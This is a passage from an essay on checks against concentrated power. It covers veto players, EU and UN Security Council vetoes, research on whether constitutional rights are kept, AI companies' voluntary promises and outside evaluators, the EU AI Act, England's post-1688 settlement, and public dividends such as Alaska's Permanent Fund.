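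Deputies don't really decide independently, which helps explain why the Sejm once worked. When they settled their differences beforehand, one deputy's agreement made another's more likely. But an outsider could still block a bill by paying one deputy to object. If a bill needed only 76 votes, the outsider would have to turn 75 deputies against it.

### Why the distance between veto players matters

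A veto player is a person or body that must agree before policy can change. George Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* (2002) that adding veto players, or moving their aims further apart, makes significant policy changes harder.

Suppose a country has 12,000 soldiers, and each veto player will accept any change that brings the army closer to the size they want. A player who wants 20,000 soldiers will accept any number between 12,000 and 28,000, since 28,000 is as far from 20,000 as 12,000 is. Another who wants 30,000 will accept any number between 12,000 and 48,000. The two can therefore agree on any number between 12,000 and 28,000.

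A third player who wants 25,000 would accept anything up to 38,000, so adding that player changes nothing. If the third player wants only 14,000, the most all three can accept is 16,000. If the third player wants 10,000, the three can't agree on any change. A veto held by someone with similar aims may therefore do little harm, but it adds little protection. A political opponent's veto is a stronger check and more likely to cause deadlock.

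*Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* questions the common assumption that countries with more veto players make firmer commitments but adapt less well to shocks. Veto players who expect to bargain with one another for years may accept an urgent change now in return for help later. This cooperation depends on their expecting to need one another, and Poland's magnates eventually stopped expecting that.

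### The European Union

All 27 members of the European Union (EU) must agree before it can adopt sanctions or change its treaties. Ovádek's *Tracking EU Member States' Vetoes* counts 44 reported vetoes by 15 countries between June 2011 and March 2025. A later count in Euronews' *Is the EU ready to drop unanimous voting* (2026) gives 48, of which Hungary cast 21.

These numbers probably understate the problem, because Ovádek includes only vetoes that someone reported. Officials may not propose a measure they expect a government to block, and a government can keep quiet if it knows another will cast the veto. But he counts a blocked statement the same as a blocked law, and the total doesn't show how many decisions passed, so the figures establish that vetoes recur without establishing that the EU is paralysed.

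In March 2026 Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, blocked a €90 billion loan to Ukraine that the EU had already agreed to, because he wanted Russian oil to flow through the Druzhba pipeline again. Verfassungsblog (2026) warned that the EU's promises lose credibility if one government can reopen a bargain to demand an unrelated concession. Orbán lost power after an April election, but Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Orbán Is Gone. Now the EU Unanimity Rule Should Go Too* (2026) noted that other governments had also used the veto to block action on human rights, and it expected more to do so.

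Other EU members have looked for ways around the unanimity rule. The Public's *EU seeks to circumvent national vetoes* reports that in December 2025 they extended a freeze on Russian assets using Article 122 of an EU treaty, which permits majority decisions during serious economic difficulties. Institute for European Policymaking's *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto* suggested that the December meeting might mark the beginning of the end of unanimity in foreign policy, but Hungary's veto three months later made that look premature.

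Abolishing the EU's veto is difficult because every member government would have to agree. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights for violating democratic values, but the Finnish think tank FIIA notes that this requires unanimity among the other members, so one ally can protect an offender.

### The UN Security Council

Only five countries have a veto in the United Nations (UN) Security Council, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, but their aims often differ widely. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes, which blocked 265 proposals. Russia and the Soviet Union before it cast 156 of them, and the United States cast 94. Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says that vetoes blocked seven draft resolutions in 2024, the most since 1986, and that divisions among the five have hindered meaningful work on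 wars in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

Defenders of the veto argue that the great powers would not have joined, or stayed in, an organisation that could authorise force against them. If so, a Council without vetoes might have been even weaker, or might have drawn its members into a war with one another. But the veto mainly protects the five governments that hold it and their allies, not the people caught up in the wars those governments disagree about.

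The veto has survived decades of criticism because amending the UN Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council. Since 2022 every veto has triggered a debate in the General Assembly, where all UN members sit, but the Assembly's resolutions carry only moral and political weight (Global Issues, *General Assembly debates Security Council's rising veto use*, 2024). Deadlock in the Council doesn't always prevent action. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Council's authorisation, after Russia and China made clear they opposed it.

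### Emergencies and deadlock during the AI transition

AI could make slow decisions more dangerous. If an automated cyberattack were spreading through hospitals and power stations, officials might have only an hour to authorise a powerful defensive system. If five institutions had to approve it, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of answering in time, all five would do so only 59 per cent of the time. Requiring only some of them to approve would be quicker, but would give each institution less power to stop an abuse.

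Deadlock can also concentrate power without an emergency, because the balance of power can shift while vetoes keep the laws the same. If a legislature can't agree on how to tax or regulate AI companies, the companies' owners can keep growing richer and more influential under the old rules, much as Poland's magnates gained from a Sejm that passed nothing. Even a legislature that agrees might act too late if someone has already released a dangerous capability that nobody can withdraw.

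A paralysed government also gives an ambitious leader an excuse to ignore the rules. The hypothetical ruler obeys a familiar constitution because he puts the chance of joint resistance at 0.6. If people blame the constitution for a disastrous deadlock, that chance might fall to 0.15, below the 0.2 needed to deter him. When Yoon declared martial law in South Korea, he accused the opposition-controlled Assembly of paralysing the government. Most of the public didn't accept his excuse, but they might have if the country had faced a real emergency.

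People who would put structure first can reply that the liberum veto was an unusually bad design. Any deputy could use it on any subject, one objection could undo a whole session's work, and it had no expiry date. A legislature's key to a military AI system would cover only that system, and the board that Hall proposed for Anthropic could delay a release by at most 90 days. Such narrow vetoes leave a government free to pass ordinary laws. They could still fail in an emergency, so their designers would need to decide in advance who may act when a keyholder can't answer, and for how long. An expiry date would also help, because removing a permanent veto usually requires the consent of the people who hold it.

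## Do written promises hold when they become costly?

An expiry date on a veto is a written rule, and governments ignore many written rules. By 2010 almost every constitution in the world promised free speech. Mila Versteeg, a legal scholar who has read about 700 constitutions, told the University of Virginia in 2018 that only 26.7 per cent of the countries making this promise fully kept it. The share was 22.9 per cent for fair trials and 12.3 per cent for bans on torture.

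These figures can't show how much a written right changes what a government does, though they make such rights look weak. A government that sometimes tortures prisoners despite a ban might torture more of them without one. To measure the effect of a right, researchers have to compare countries that adopted it with similar countries that didn't.

### Which rights make a difference

In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), Versteeg and another legal scholar, Adam Chilton, made this comparison for six political rights in 186 countries. They expected organisational rights, which people exercise through a body such as a union or party that can defend the right, to work better than rights that people exercise alone.

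Governments choose which rights to promise, so simply comparing countries that have a right with those that lack it would mislead. A government that already tolerates unions gives up little by promising to, while a dictator may promise many rights to impress foreigners. Chilton and Versteeg therefore used the other promises in each constitution to gauge how willing the country was to make promises in general. They then matched countries that had a right with countries that lacked it but seemed about as likely to adopt it, and compared how the governments behaved. Suppose two countries have similar incomes, political systems and constitutional promises, but only one promises a right to unionise. If workers in that country can organise more freely, the clause may be part of the reason.

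Governments that had promised the right to form parties and unions respected those rights more. Promises of free expression and free movement made no detectable difference. The effect of promising religious freedom was in between, and people practise religion both alone and in congregations. In a separate study, *The Failure of Constitutional Torture Prohibitions*, Chilton and Versteeg (2015) found no evidence that constitutional bans had reduced torture. That fits their theory, since prisoners cannot easily organise.

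Their explanation depends on timing. A government adopts a right when promising it is easy or popular, perhaps just after a revolution. Organisations then have some years to recruit members, raise money and open offices. If a later government tries to take the right back, it faces organisations that would lose a great deal and are able to resist. In Greif and Laitin's terms, the right is self-reinforcing, because the people who use it strengthen the organisations that defend it. A union also gives its members benefits in return for their dues, while a free-speech group has to rely on people who care about the cause.

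Russia's 1993 constitution promised both free speech and freedom of religion. Free speech declined almost immediately. Many religious groups appeared after the Soviet Union fell, and when the authorities tried to favour the Russian Orthodox Church, smaller groups resisted and cited the constitution. Versteeg noted that the government passed a comprehensive law restricting religious freedom only in 2016, after several failed attempts.

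Matching can't rule out causes that researchers haven't measured. Two countries with similar incomes and constitutions can still have very different labour movements. A strong labour movement might force a government to write down a right to unionise and also stop it from breaking up unions, so the clause would look effective even if it did nothing. The Russian case helps a little, because many of the religious groups formed only after the state had given them room, but it covers only one country.

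### Slowing a government down

Chilton and Versteeg extended their work in a 2020 book, *How Constitutional Rights Matter*, which covered 194 countries from 1946 to 2016 and included case studies of Russia, Poland, Myanmar, Colombia and Tunisia. This time they counted religious freedom as an organisational right, alongside the rights to form unions and parties. All three were associated with better treatment in practice. They found no such link for the rights to free speech, free movement, education or health care, or for bans on torture.

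Even the rights that worked had limited power. Chilton and Versteeg, in *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, compare them to speed bumps, because a government determined enough to repress people will eventually succeed. Organisations make repression slower and harder by persuading people that the government has crossed a line and assuring them that others will join a protest. This can also happen under an autocrat who uses the constitution to make his own powers look legitimate and so can't openly dismiss the rest of it.

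A delay of twenty years, as with religion in Russia, matters a lot to the people who live through it. During the AI transition, a delay could also give the public time to build defences that don't depend on labour. But unions protect themselves largely by threatening to strike, so they may be less able to delay a government as machines take over their members' work. Churches depend less on their members' jobs, and so do parties, as long as elections still decide who governs.

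For the book, Chilton and Versteeg also tested whether ordinary people will defend a constitution that their government is breaking. In April 2017 Turkey blocked Wikipedia. That September, interviewers questioned 1,335 people across the country and told some of them, chosen at random, that the ban clearly violated the constitution. *Turkey's Wikipedia Ban and Popular Support for Violating Constitutional Rights* reports that 93 per cent of respondents agreed in general that the government shouldn't violate the constitution. Yet 47 per cent of those told about the violation supported the ban, compared with 39 per cent of those not told, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people who had voted for the governing party, support was 88 per cent with the information and 66 per cent without it. Chilton and Versteeg suspect that these voters took the violation as a sign that the ban must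 be important.

This finding weakens the case for written rights, but the interviews did not test whether a clause can serve as a focal point. A focal point works by changing what people expect others to know and do, and each person was interviewed privately, so they learned nothing about anyone else. Turkey was also under a state of emergency, so some people may have been reluctant to criticise the government to a stranger. Still, a clause is unlikely to unite people against a violation that many of them support. Surveys during the Covid-19 pandemic gave similar results. In *Support for Constitutional Rights During Crisis*, Chilton, Cope and colleagues (2023) concluded that constitutional considerations may do little to make the public restrain a government in an emergency.

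### Long lists and sham constitutions

Chilton and Versteeg (2025), in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, followed 96 new constitutions and found that respect for rights eroded more after countries adopted ones with long lists of rights. Countries in the top quarter for number of rights later scored about a third of a standard deviation lower than the others on a general measure of human rights.

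Chilton and Versteeg suggest that a long list of rights gives a ruler excuses for violating some of them. No government can afford to fulfil every right at once, and some rights conflict. In Russia, Vladimir Putin's government cited the protection of children, the family and human dignity to justify restricting speech. When a ruler can quote the constitution in his own defence, citizens will find it harder to agree that he has broken it. Chilton and Versteeg believe long lists cause some of the harm but say they can't definitively establish this. The causation could also run the other way, if people who expect their government to abuse them demand more rights.

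In an earlier study, *Sham Constitutions*, Versteeg and David Law measured the gap between the rights constitutions promise and the rights governments uphold. Law summarised it in I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (2012). Countries that promised many rights and failed to uphold them scored worst, with Sudan at the bottom and Zimbabwe just above it. A country that promised little scored fairly well however badly it treated people. Law called Uganda's record "undeniably bad", but the country wasn't among the 25 worst shams. The scores help identify broken promises, but they don't show which promises the public should seek, because a government could improve its score by deleting rights.

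### Linos's criticisms

Katerina Linos, a law professor at Berkeley, admired the 2020 book, but in *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis* she objected to its theory that defending rights is a form of coordination, because the people involved, unlike Hardin's drivers, want conflicting things. She also doubted that vague clauses help, since a promise that everyone has free speech may settle as little as a rule telling drivers to use whichever side is safest.

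She also criticizes the theory for leaving out courts and police, which may enforce rights directly, without a crowd behind them. Her other objection is that the theory is static, so it cannot account for a generation of leaders who grow up believing in rights that their predecessors only pretended to accept.

Linos used the pandemic to test the theory further by comparing religion with schooling, both of which governments restricted because they bring people together. Religious groups lobbied, protested and sued. Most American states exempted them from some distancing rules, though the Supreme Court rejected several churches' requests for broader exemptions. School closures affected more than 1.6 billion pupils at their peak in April 2020, yet parents rarely sued as a group. Teachers were better organised, and many of them wanted lessons to stay online. Linos thought this gave the theory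 some support, but that it was too early for a firm answer because governments had restricted every right the book examined. The teachers' success also illustrates the risk that an organisation will put its own members first.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

AI companies' promises are too few and too recent to study by matching, as Chilton and Versteeg did with constitutions. But for each promise, we can ask who could punish the company for breaking it.

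In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would determine the pace of development. That may be right, but a promise to pause is hardest to keep, and so most needs protection, when rivals are close behind. Anthropic could remove the pledge without breaking it, and although employees could have resigned and customers could have left, none of them had a legal claim that would have forced the company to keep it.

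Anthropic can also rewrite Claude's constitution, as Hall complained. The document covers only the company's general-access models, and press reports in January 2026 said Anthropic would not necessarily train versions for the US military on it. If so, those versions might lack the rule against helping anyone seize power illegitimately, even though they would be the most useful ones to a plotter inside a government. Customers who saw the ordinary Claude ignoring its constitution could complain publicly or switch to another model, but very few people outside the government could inspect a military version.

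In its dispute with the US Defense Department, Anthropic kept a promise and suffered for it. The department, which had a contract with the company worth up to $200 million, wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. When the company still refused in February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department labelled it a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

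The episode is evidence that a company will sometimes accept a large loss to keep a limit it has set. It also shows that one refusal may achieve little. Anthropic was easy to replace, like the lone official in Dragu and Polborn's model. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order, though it said the agreement contained similar limits.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

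In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed a voluntary White House accord that month, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic acted on its promise fairly quickly. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says six researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports. It could ask for redactions only in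 narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR could tell the public about any redactions.

The first results were mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, which is much broader than the categories in the October report. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. They know that evidence was removed only because METR had kept the right to say so.

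Like the organisations in Chilton and Versteeg's theory, METR has a reason to object if Anthropic takes away its access, because its work depends on that access. But this dependence could also make an evaluator cautious, as it did the judges whose salaries Pennsylvania's legislature controlled. METR's frankness about the redactions is a good sign. METR could embarrass Anthropic by reporting a broken promise, and customers or regulators might react, but as a nonprofit it has no power to fine the company.

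On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI said it was meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. This was only a first phase, so OpenAI may still grant that access. Even so, a company can point to a loosely worded joint promise when it falls short of a more exact promise of its own.

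Nobody can take a company to court just for breaking the accord. The president could criticise the company or cancel its federal contracts, and Anthropic's experience in February suggests how much that might hurt. But a president who can punish companies at his own discretion might punish them as readily for refusing him a favour as for neglecting an audit.

### Rules with an outside enforcer

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models that a company can't escape by editing its own policy, and the European Commission enforces them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the models' developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market.

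The fines may still be too small to deter the most profitable violations. A company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk a fine of at most €1.5 billion. If it could gain €10 billion by breaking a rule, the fine alone would not deter it, even if it were certain to be fined. Losing access to European customers might deter it, if those customers were worth more to it than the gain.

Illinois's audit law makes outside checks compulsory rather than voluntary, so state officials can act against a developer that refuses one. California's law gives a company's own promises some legal force by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not prevent another company from dropping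 a pledge to pause.

These laws protect the public better than a voluntary pledge because the company neither employs the enforcer nor can dismiss it. But they depend on a government that wants to enforce them. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a state attorney general could do little to stop a president who wanted to misuse a military model.

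## England after 1688: money, soldiers and written limits

After 1688, England's kings kept to written limits that earlier kings had evaded, even though no attorney general could prosecute a king. Political economists often use the case to show how a powerful government can bind itself, and in *The Enlightened Absolutists* Hall offers it to AI companies as an example. But scholars still disagree about whether the limits worked because of their terms or because the kings needed money and soldiers.

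### Two kings and their incomes

When James II came to the throne in 1685, an unusually friendly Parliament granted him most of his revenue for life. The Crown had recently issued new charters to many boroughs, which shut out much of the opposition. Only one of the 104 members these boroughs returned belonged to the Whigs, the party that had tried to keep James, a Catholic, off the throne. James received about £1.9 million a year, slightly more than the £1.8 million his government was spending by 1688. He could keep a large army without asking for more money, and Parliament never sat again in his reign after 1685.

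In November 1688 James II's son-in-law, William of Orange, who led the Dutch Republic, landed in England with an army at the invitation of leading English politicians. Several of James's senior officers changed sides, and he fled to France. Parliament gave the throne to William and his wife, Mary, in what became known as the Glorious Revolution. William wanted the customs duties for life, but Parliament granted them for successive terms of six months, six months, one year, four years and five years.

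Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, measured how much this weakened the king. A threat to stop someone's income next year matters more than a threat to stop it in eight years, so Cox discounted the threat by 10 per cent for each year the king could keep the money. If *T* is the yearly revenue that Parliament could end after *n* years, and *P* is the revenue it couldn't end, the threat is worth this share of the king's income:

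*T* × 1.1⁻ⁿ / (*P* + *T*).

William and Mary had about £2.9 million a year, of which Cox counts only £0.7 million as permanent. He assumes that the other £2.2 million could run out in a year, so the threat of losing it was worth about £2 million, or 69 per cent of their income, compared with 7 per cent for James II.

### How the limits worked together

According to Cox, a Stuart king who wanted to escape Parliament's control could try to fill it with his supporters, find enough legal revenue to rule without it, or crush it by force. Any one of these would have been enough, so Parliament had to block all three.

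The Bill of Rights of 1689 was the first statute to ban a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. The ban could not physically stop a king from recruiting, but he would have to break the law while he was still building his army, which would give his opponents longer to organise. The Bill also made it illegal to raise money without Parliament's consent or for longer than Parliament had granted it. James had started collecting customs before Parliament granted them.

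Parliament controlled the army's discipline as well as its existence. In March 1689 soldiers loyal to James mutinied at Ipswich, and Parliament responded with the first Mutiny Act, which let military courts punish mutiny and desertion, with death if necessary. The Act lasted only about seven months, and later Acts renewed the power, usually for a year at a time. A king who stopped calling Parliament would therefore lose his legal means of disciplining troops at home. This threat was probably weaker than the threat to stop the troops' pay, since the army stayed together when Parliament let the Mutiny Act lapse for several years from 1698.

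Short grants closed the second route, since William couldn't pay for his government without new ones. Parliament increasingly specified how he could spend the money, a practice called appropriation, and in 1691 it set up a commission to examine the accounts. Because Parliament met every year, it could respond if the accounts showed that ministers had misspent one grant before it approved the next.

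Cutting off money during a war, however, might have lost the war, and a king who knew this might have ignored the threat. Parliament gradually found a more usable punishment. It insisted that the king act only on the advice of ministers, and it could withhold money until he dismissed a minister whose advice it disliked. This was more usable because William could dismiss the minister and still pay his troops.

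Parliament had more trouble stopping kings from buying its members' support with well-paid offices. The Act of Settlement of 1701 barred anyone who held a Crown office from sitting in the House of Commons, but within six years Parliament weakened the ban to let members accept many offices if they gave up their seats and won re-election.

### The lenders

Taxes came in slowly, and William needed money at once for his war against Louis XIV of France. Earlier kings had given lenders good reason to refuse. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest but not the principal, then paid no interest for several years. The lenders did not get their money back until 1628. In 1672 Charles II suspended payments on more than £1 million of debt.

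From 1693 Parliament authorised long-term loans and set aside particular taxes to pay the interest. In 1694 the government invited subscribers to a £1.2 million loan to form the Bank of England, and they took up the whole loan within about a fortnight. The Bank could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent, and it could not have kept paying its own creditors if the government had stopped paying interest. Its owners therefore had a strong motive to defend Parliament's control of the debt, and they had the leverage to do so because the government would need to borrow from them again.

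North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, used these loans as their main evidence that the settlement was self-enforcing. They argued that wanting to borrow again gives a king a reason to repay, but not a strong enough one when he is fighting for survival and cares little about next year's credit. After 1688 he also needed Parliament's agreement to change the terms of a loan, and many of its members represented the people who would lose from the change. The king kept to the bargain because Parliament had already removed two kings and could remove another, and because in return it gave him enough money to fight France.

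North and Weingast thought several things kept Parliament from using its new power to seize property itself. Parliament could approve only spending that the Crown had proposed, so neither could easily reward its friends without the other. Judges no longer served at the king's pleasure, as they had when the early Stuarts dismissed chief justices who ruled against them. The Whigs' commercial supporters also wanted courts free from political interference.

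The government owed about £1 million in 1688, £16.7 million in 1697 and £54 million in 1720. It paid 14 per cent interest on its first long-term loan in 1693, between 6 and 8 per cent later in the decade, and 3 per cent on a loan in 1731. Lenders normally charge more as a borrower's debts grow, so North and Weingast took the fall in rates as a sign that the government had become much more trustworthy.

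### Did property and loans become safer?

If kings had been seizing property before 1688, investors should have demanded higher returns to compensate for the risk, and those returns should have fallen afterwards. The economic historian Gregory Clark tested this in 1996 using the land, houses, tithes and private bonds that charities held between 1540 and 1837. He found no fall, and concluded that property had been secure since at least 1600. Sussman's *Financial Developments in London* cites Clark as showing that the revolution had no significant effect on returns to capital.

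Cox replies that a greedy king would probably have left charities until last. He points instead to projects that needed permission from the Crown or Parliament, such as toll roads and navigable rivers. Dan Bogart found that investors completed about as much of this work in the 15 years from 1695 as in the 85 years from 1604 to 1688. Some of this increase may have come from Parliament meeting more often and handling private bills faster, rather than from the Crown becoming less likely to seize a finished road. Cox accepts much of Clark's case, and thinks ordinary property was little safer after 1688 because the Stuarts had mainly threatened Parliament's rights.

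Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, also found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability. They moved with Dutch rates, which suggests that the wider European market explained some of the change. Debt per person remained lower in Britain than in Holland until about 1780. In the early 1690s England was paying about 10 per cent on short-term loans, while France, whose king had no comparable parliament to restrain him, could offer 5 per cent on long-term ones. Sussman and Yafeh concluded that financial markets don't reward institutional reform in the short run.

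Cox answers that interest rates are a poor test of trust. A lender who charges 30 per cent to a king who might not repay gives him a stronger reason to default, so it is safer to lend him little and only for a short time. England had no long-term funded debt before 1693 but had £29.6 million by 1715. Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, also call the interest rates a "red herring" for this reason.

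The amount of debt also has a weakness as evidence, because it depends on how much a government wants to borrow, and William was fighting an expensive war. Cox therefore looked at the loans Parliament authorised in peacetime. Under James II, these were worth about 5 per cent of the Crown's income each year. In 1699 and 1700, after the war with France had ended, the figure was 46 per cent. War can't explain all of that increase, though Parliament was still dealing with the war's costs.

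The loans are good evidence that lenders trusted a king acting with Parliament more than a king acting alone. They are much weaker evidence for North and Weingast's claim that the settlement made private property safer in general.

### Rules or party?

Lenders may also have trusted the people in government more than its rules. In *What We Can Learn From the Early History of Sovereign Debt* (2015), the political scientist David Stasavage describes one common account of early public debt as an impartial story about limits on rulers, shared government, monitoring and transparency. His research on Britain emphasises party control, particularly the Whigs' long dominance after 1715. Many of the government's lenders were Whigs. When their rivals, the Tories, took office in 1710, the Bill of Rights stayed the same, but Whig financiers lost confidence in the government and refused to lend to it, which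 set off an international financial crisis.

Pincus and Robinson go further and argue that the settlement contained very few new rules. It called for frequent parliaments, but a statute from the reign of Edward III had already required one every year. Parliament had set up bodies to examine public accounts in 1644 and 1667, and had abolished the courts that enforced royal proclamations in 1641. Deposing James was a stern warning to future kings, but the beheading of his father, Charles I, had already given them one in 1649. Pincus and Robinson also doubt that government became more predictable, because there were several failed rebellions in the following decades and a civil war in 1715.

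In their account, trade had made towns and merchants richer, and the Whigs wanted a strong state that would serve them. William generally sympathised with the Tories, but most of them wanted a shorter, cheaper war fought mainly at sea. Only the Whigs would pay for the large land war he wanted. During the war, England had an average of more than 115,000 men under arms and spent an average of nearly £5.5 million a year on the military. William's permanent income would have covered about an eighth of that spending.

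William also made himself more dependent on Parliament than he had to be. In 1689 he gave up a hearth tax that had brought James £200,000 a year. Pincus and Robinson conclude that nothing in the written settlement forced him to accept Parliament's growing power, and that he did so because he wanted the war and needed the Whigs' money to fight it.

This objection is strong against North and Weingast, but it only partly applies to Cox's version of the argument, which depends on the time limits in the laws granting revenue. Parliament's right to approve taxes is much less useful once it has approved them for the monarch's life. The Whigs and Tories disagreed about the war, but both supported short grants from 1689 onwards, so the limits did not depend on one party staying in power.

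### What the written limits added

Charles I's reign helps to separate the effect of written limits from the effect of the Crown's need for money. In 1628 he accepted the Petition of Right, which barred him from taxing people without Parliament's consent, much like the 1689 Bill of Rights. The limit failed while he could manage without Parliament's money. He ruled for eleven years without calling a Parliament, and new customs charges almost made him solvent in the 1630s. He called Parliament again in 1640 because a rebellion in Scotland had left him needing an army he couldn't afford.

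A need for money doesn't always force a king to share power. Louis XIV fought the same expensive wars as William but gave up little authority, because he had enough control over French taxes to finance them without a parliament's approval. In England the king legally needed Parliament's consent, and his need for money made him seek it. Time limits on Parliament's grants then forced him to keep seeking it. When a grant expired, the king lost his right to the money even if Parliament did nothing, whereas an ordinary right protects people only if someone acts when a ruler breaks it. He could still try to collect the money illegally, as James briefly did, but he would then depend on customs officers to demand it and merchants to pay.

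This suggests that the Crown's need for money was the main restraint on its power, and that the written limits determined who benefited from that restraint. They served members of Parliament and the property owners they represented much better than other people. For example, merchants petitioned Parliament against the Royal African Company's monopoly, and when Parliament opened the trade to them in 1698, they greatly expanded the traffic in enslaved people.

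The role of soldiers is harder to judge. North and Weingast write that if England had had a standing army, the Crown would have controlled it and the country's future would very likely have been different. That fits Charles I, who had no standing army when his quarrel with Parliament became a war in 1642. It fits 1688 badly, because James had a standing army but could not rely on it to fight for him, and he lost his throne after some of its leading officers deserted.

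Parliament's control over soldiers faced its clearest test after peace came in 1697. William had commanded a victorious army and wanted to keep it large, but Parliament cut his forces in England to 7,000 men and made him send his Dutch guards home. He was angry enough to draft a speech giving up the throne, but he could not pay the army without Parliament, and he complied.

### A Crown that needed neither money nor men

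We can only infer which limits on the Crown would have survived if it could have paid for and staffed its own army, because no English king after 1688 could. James II came closest to planning for this. Pincus and Robinson argue that he hoped to fill his treasury from a reorganised empire in North America, the West Indies and India, with little oversight from Parliament. In the sixteenth century, silver and gold mines that Spain's monarchs owned in the Americas had helped the Crown of Castile increase its revenue about fifteenfold.

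If William had drawn £5.5 million a year from his own mines, he would not have needed yearly grants, and Parliament could not have used them to control his spending or remove his ministers. The Bank's owners could not have punished him by refusing a loan. He might have escaped these controls without breaking the Bill of Rights, which limited the taxes he could raise but not his other income. The Bill required Parliament to meet frequently but set no interval, and its ban on standing armies applied only in peacetime, so a king who was always at war could have kept his troops.

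The king's soldiers could still have deserted him, as James's officers did. He could have paid them to serve, but he would have been less sure of their loyalty. If he could also have replaced them with machines that always obeyed, he would not have had to fear desertion or needed a Mutiny Act. People could still have used the Bill of Rights to tell when he broke the law. But in 1688 James's opponents had a Dutch army as well as a legal complaint. Without an armed ally, they might have agreed that the king was a tyrant and been unable to do anything about it.

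Short grants might still restrain such a ruler if his machines regularly needed something he could not supply himself, such as electricity, spare parts or an authorisation code that expires. Parliament would have to control that supply as firmly as it controlled William's money.

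## Do dividends and public funds create their own defenders?

William III needed Parliament's money, so Parliament could restrain him by withholding it. A public dividend goes from a government or fund to citizens, so they have no money to withhold. It may still give them a motive to defend the source of the payment. The Bank of England's owners defended Parliament's control of the debt because their income depended on it, and supporters of public dividends expect people who receive a regular payment to act the same way.

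### How a pension made older Americans politically active

A policy can change the politics around it, for example by giving its recipients money, free time and a reason to organise. Political scientists call this policy feedback. When the feedback helps the policy survive, it is a case of what Greif and Laitin call self-reinforcement.

The best-studied example is Social Security, the American state pension. Congress created it in 1935, but most older people didn't benefit until the 1950s, as Harvard Magazine notes. At that time older people took part in politics less than younger people did, but by 1996 they were more likely to vote than any younger group.

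Many other things changed over those decades, so the political scientist Andrea Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, looked for evidence of the pension's own effect. Richer Americans are usually more active in politics, but poorer pensioners depend much more on Social Security. In 1992 it supplied over 80 per cent of income for the poorest two-fifths of older people and 18 per cent for the richest fifth. If dependence makes people politically active, poorer pensioners should be more active than richer ones when the pension is at stake.

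In a 1990 survey, older people with lower incomes were more likely to have complained to an official about Social Security payments. Those with middling incomes, not the richest, were the most likely to vote or donate with the programme in mind. Political parties reinforced the pattern by contacting poorer pensioners as often as richer ones, whereas among younger people they contacted the better-off more often.

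The evidence on complaints is thin, because the survey included only 235 older people and few of them had complained. Some complaints may have been about a missing cheque, which poorer people would chase whether or not the pension had made them politically active. But events in Congress fit Campbell's account. In May 1981 the Reagan administration proposed steep cuts for people who retired early, and the Senate voted 96 to 0 against them within days. Two years later Congress raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67, but so gradually that the change affected nobody over 45. Pensioners and people close to retirement protected themselves much better than people who would retire decades later.

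Social Security gave older people time for politics and a reason to vote. But their right to vote does not come from the program, so they can defend their pensions by voting and taking part in politics only while politicians have to answer to voters.

### Governor Hammond's plan for Alaska

In 1969 Alaska sold oil leases at Prudhoe Bay for about $900 million, several times its annual budget, and spent the money within a few years. Many residents thought the state had wasted it. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment to save part of the oil income in what became the Alaska Permanent Fund. The amendment, which appears in the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*, requires the state to deposit at least a quarter of its mineral royalties and certain related payments. The state may use the principal only for income-producing investments,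 and the income goes to the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law".

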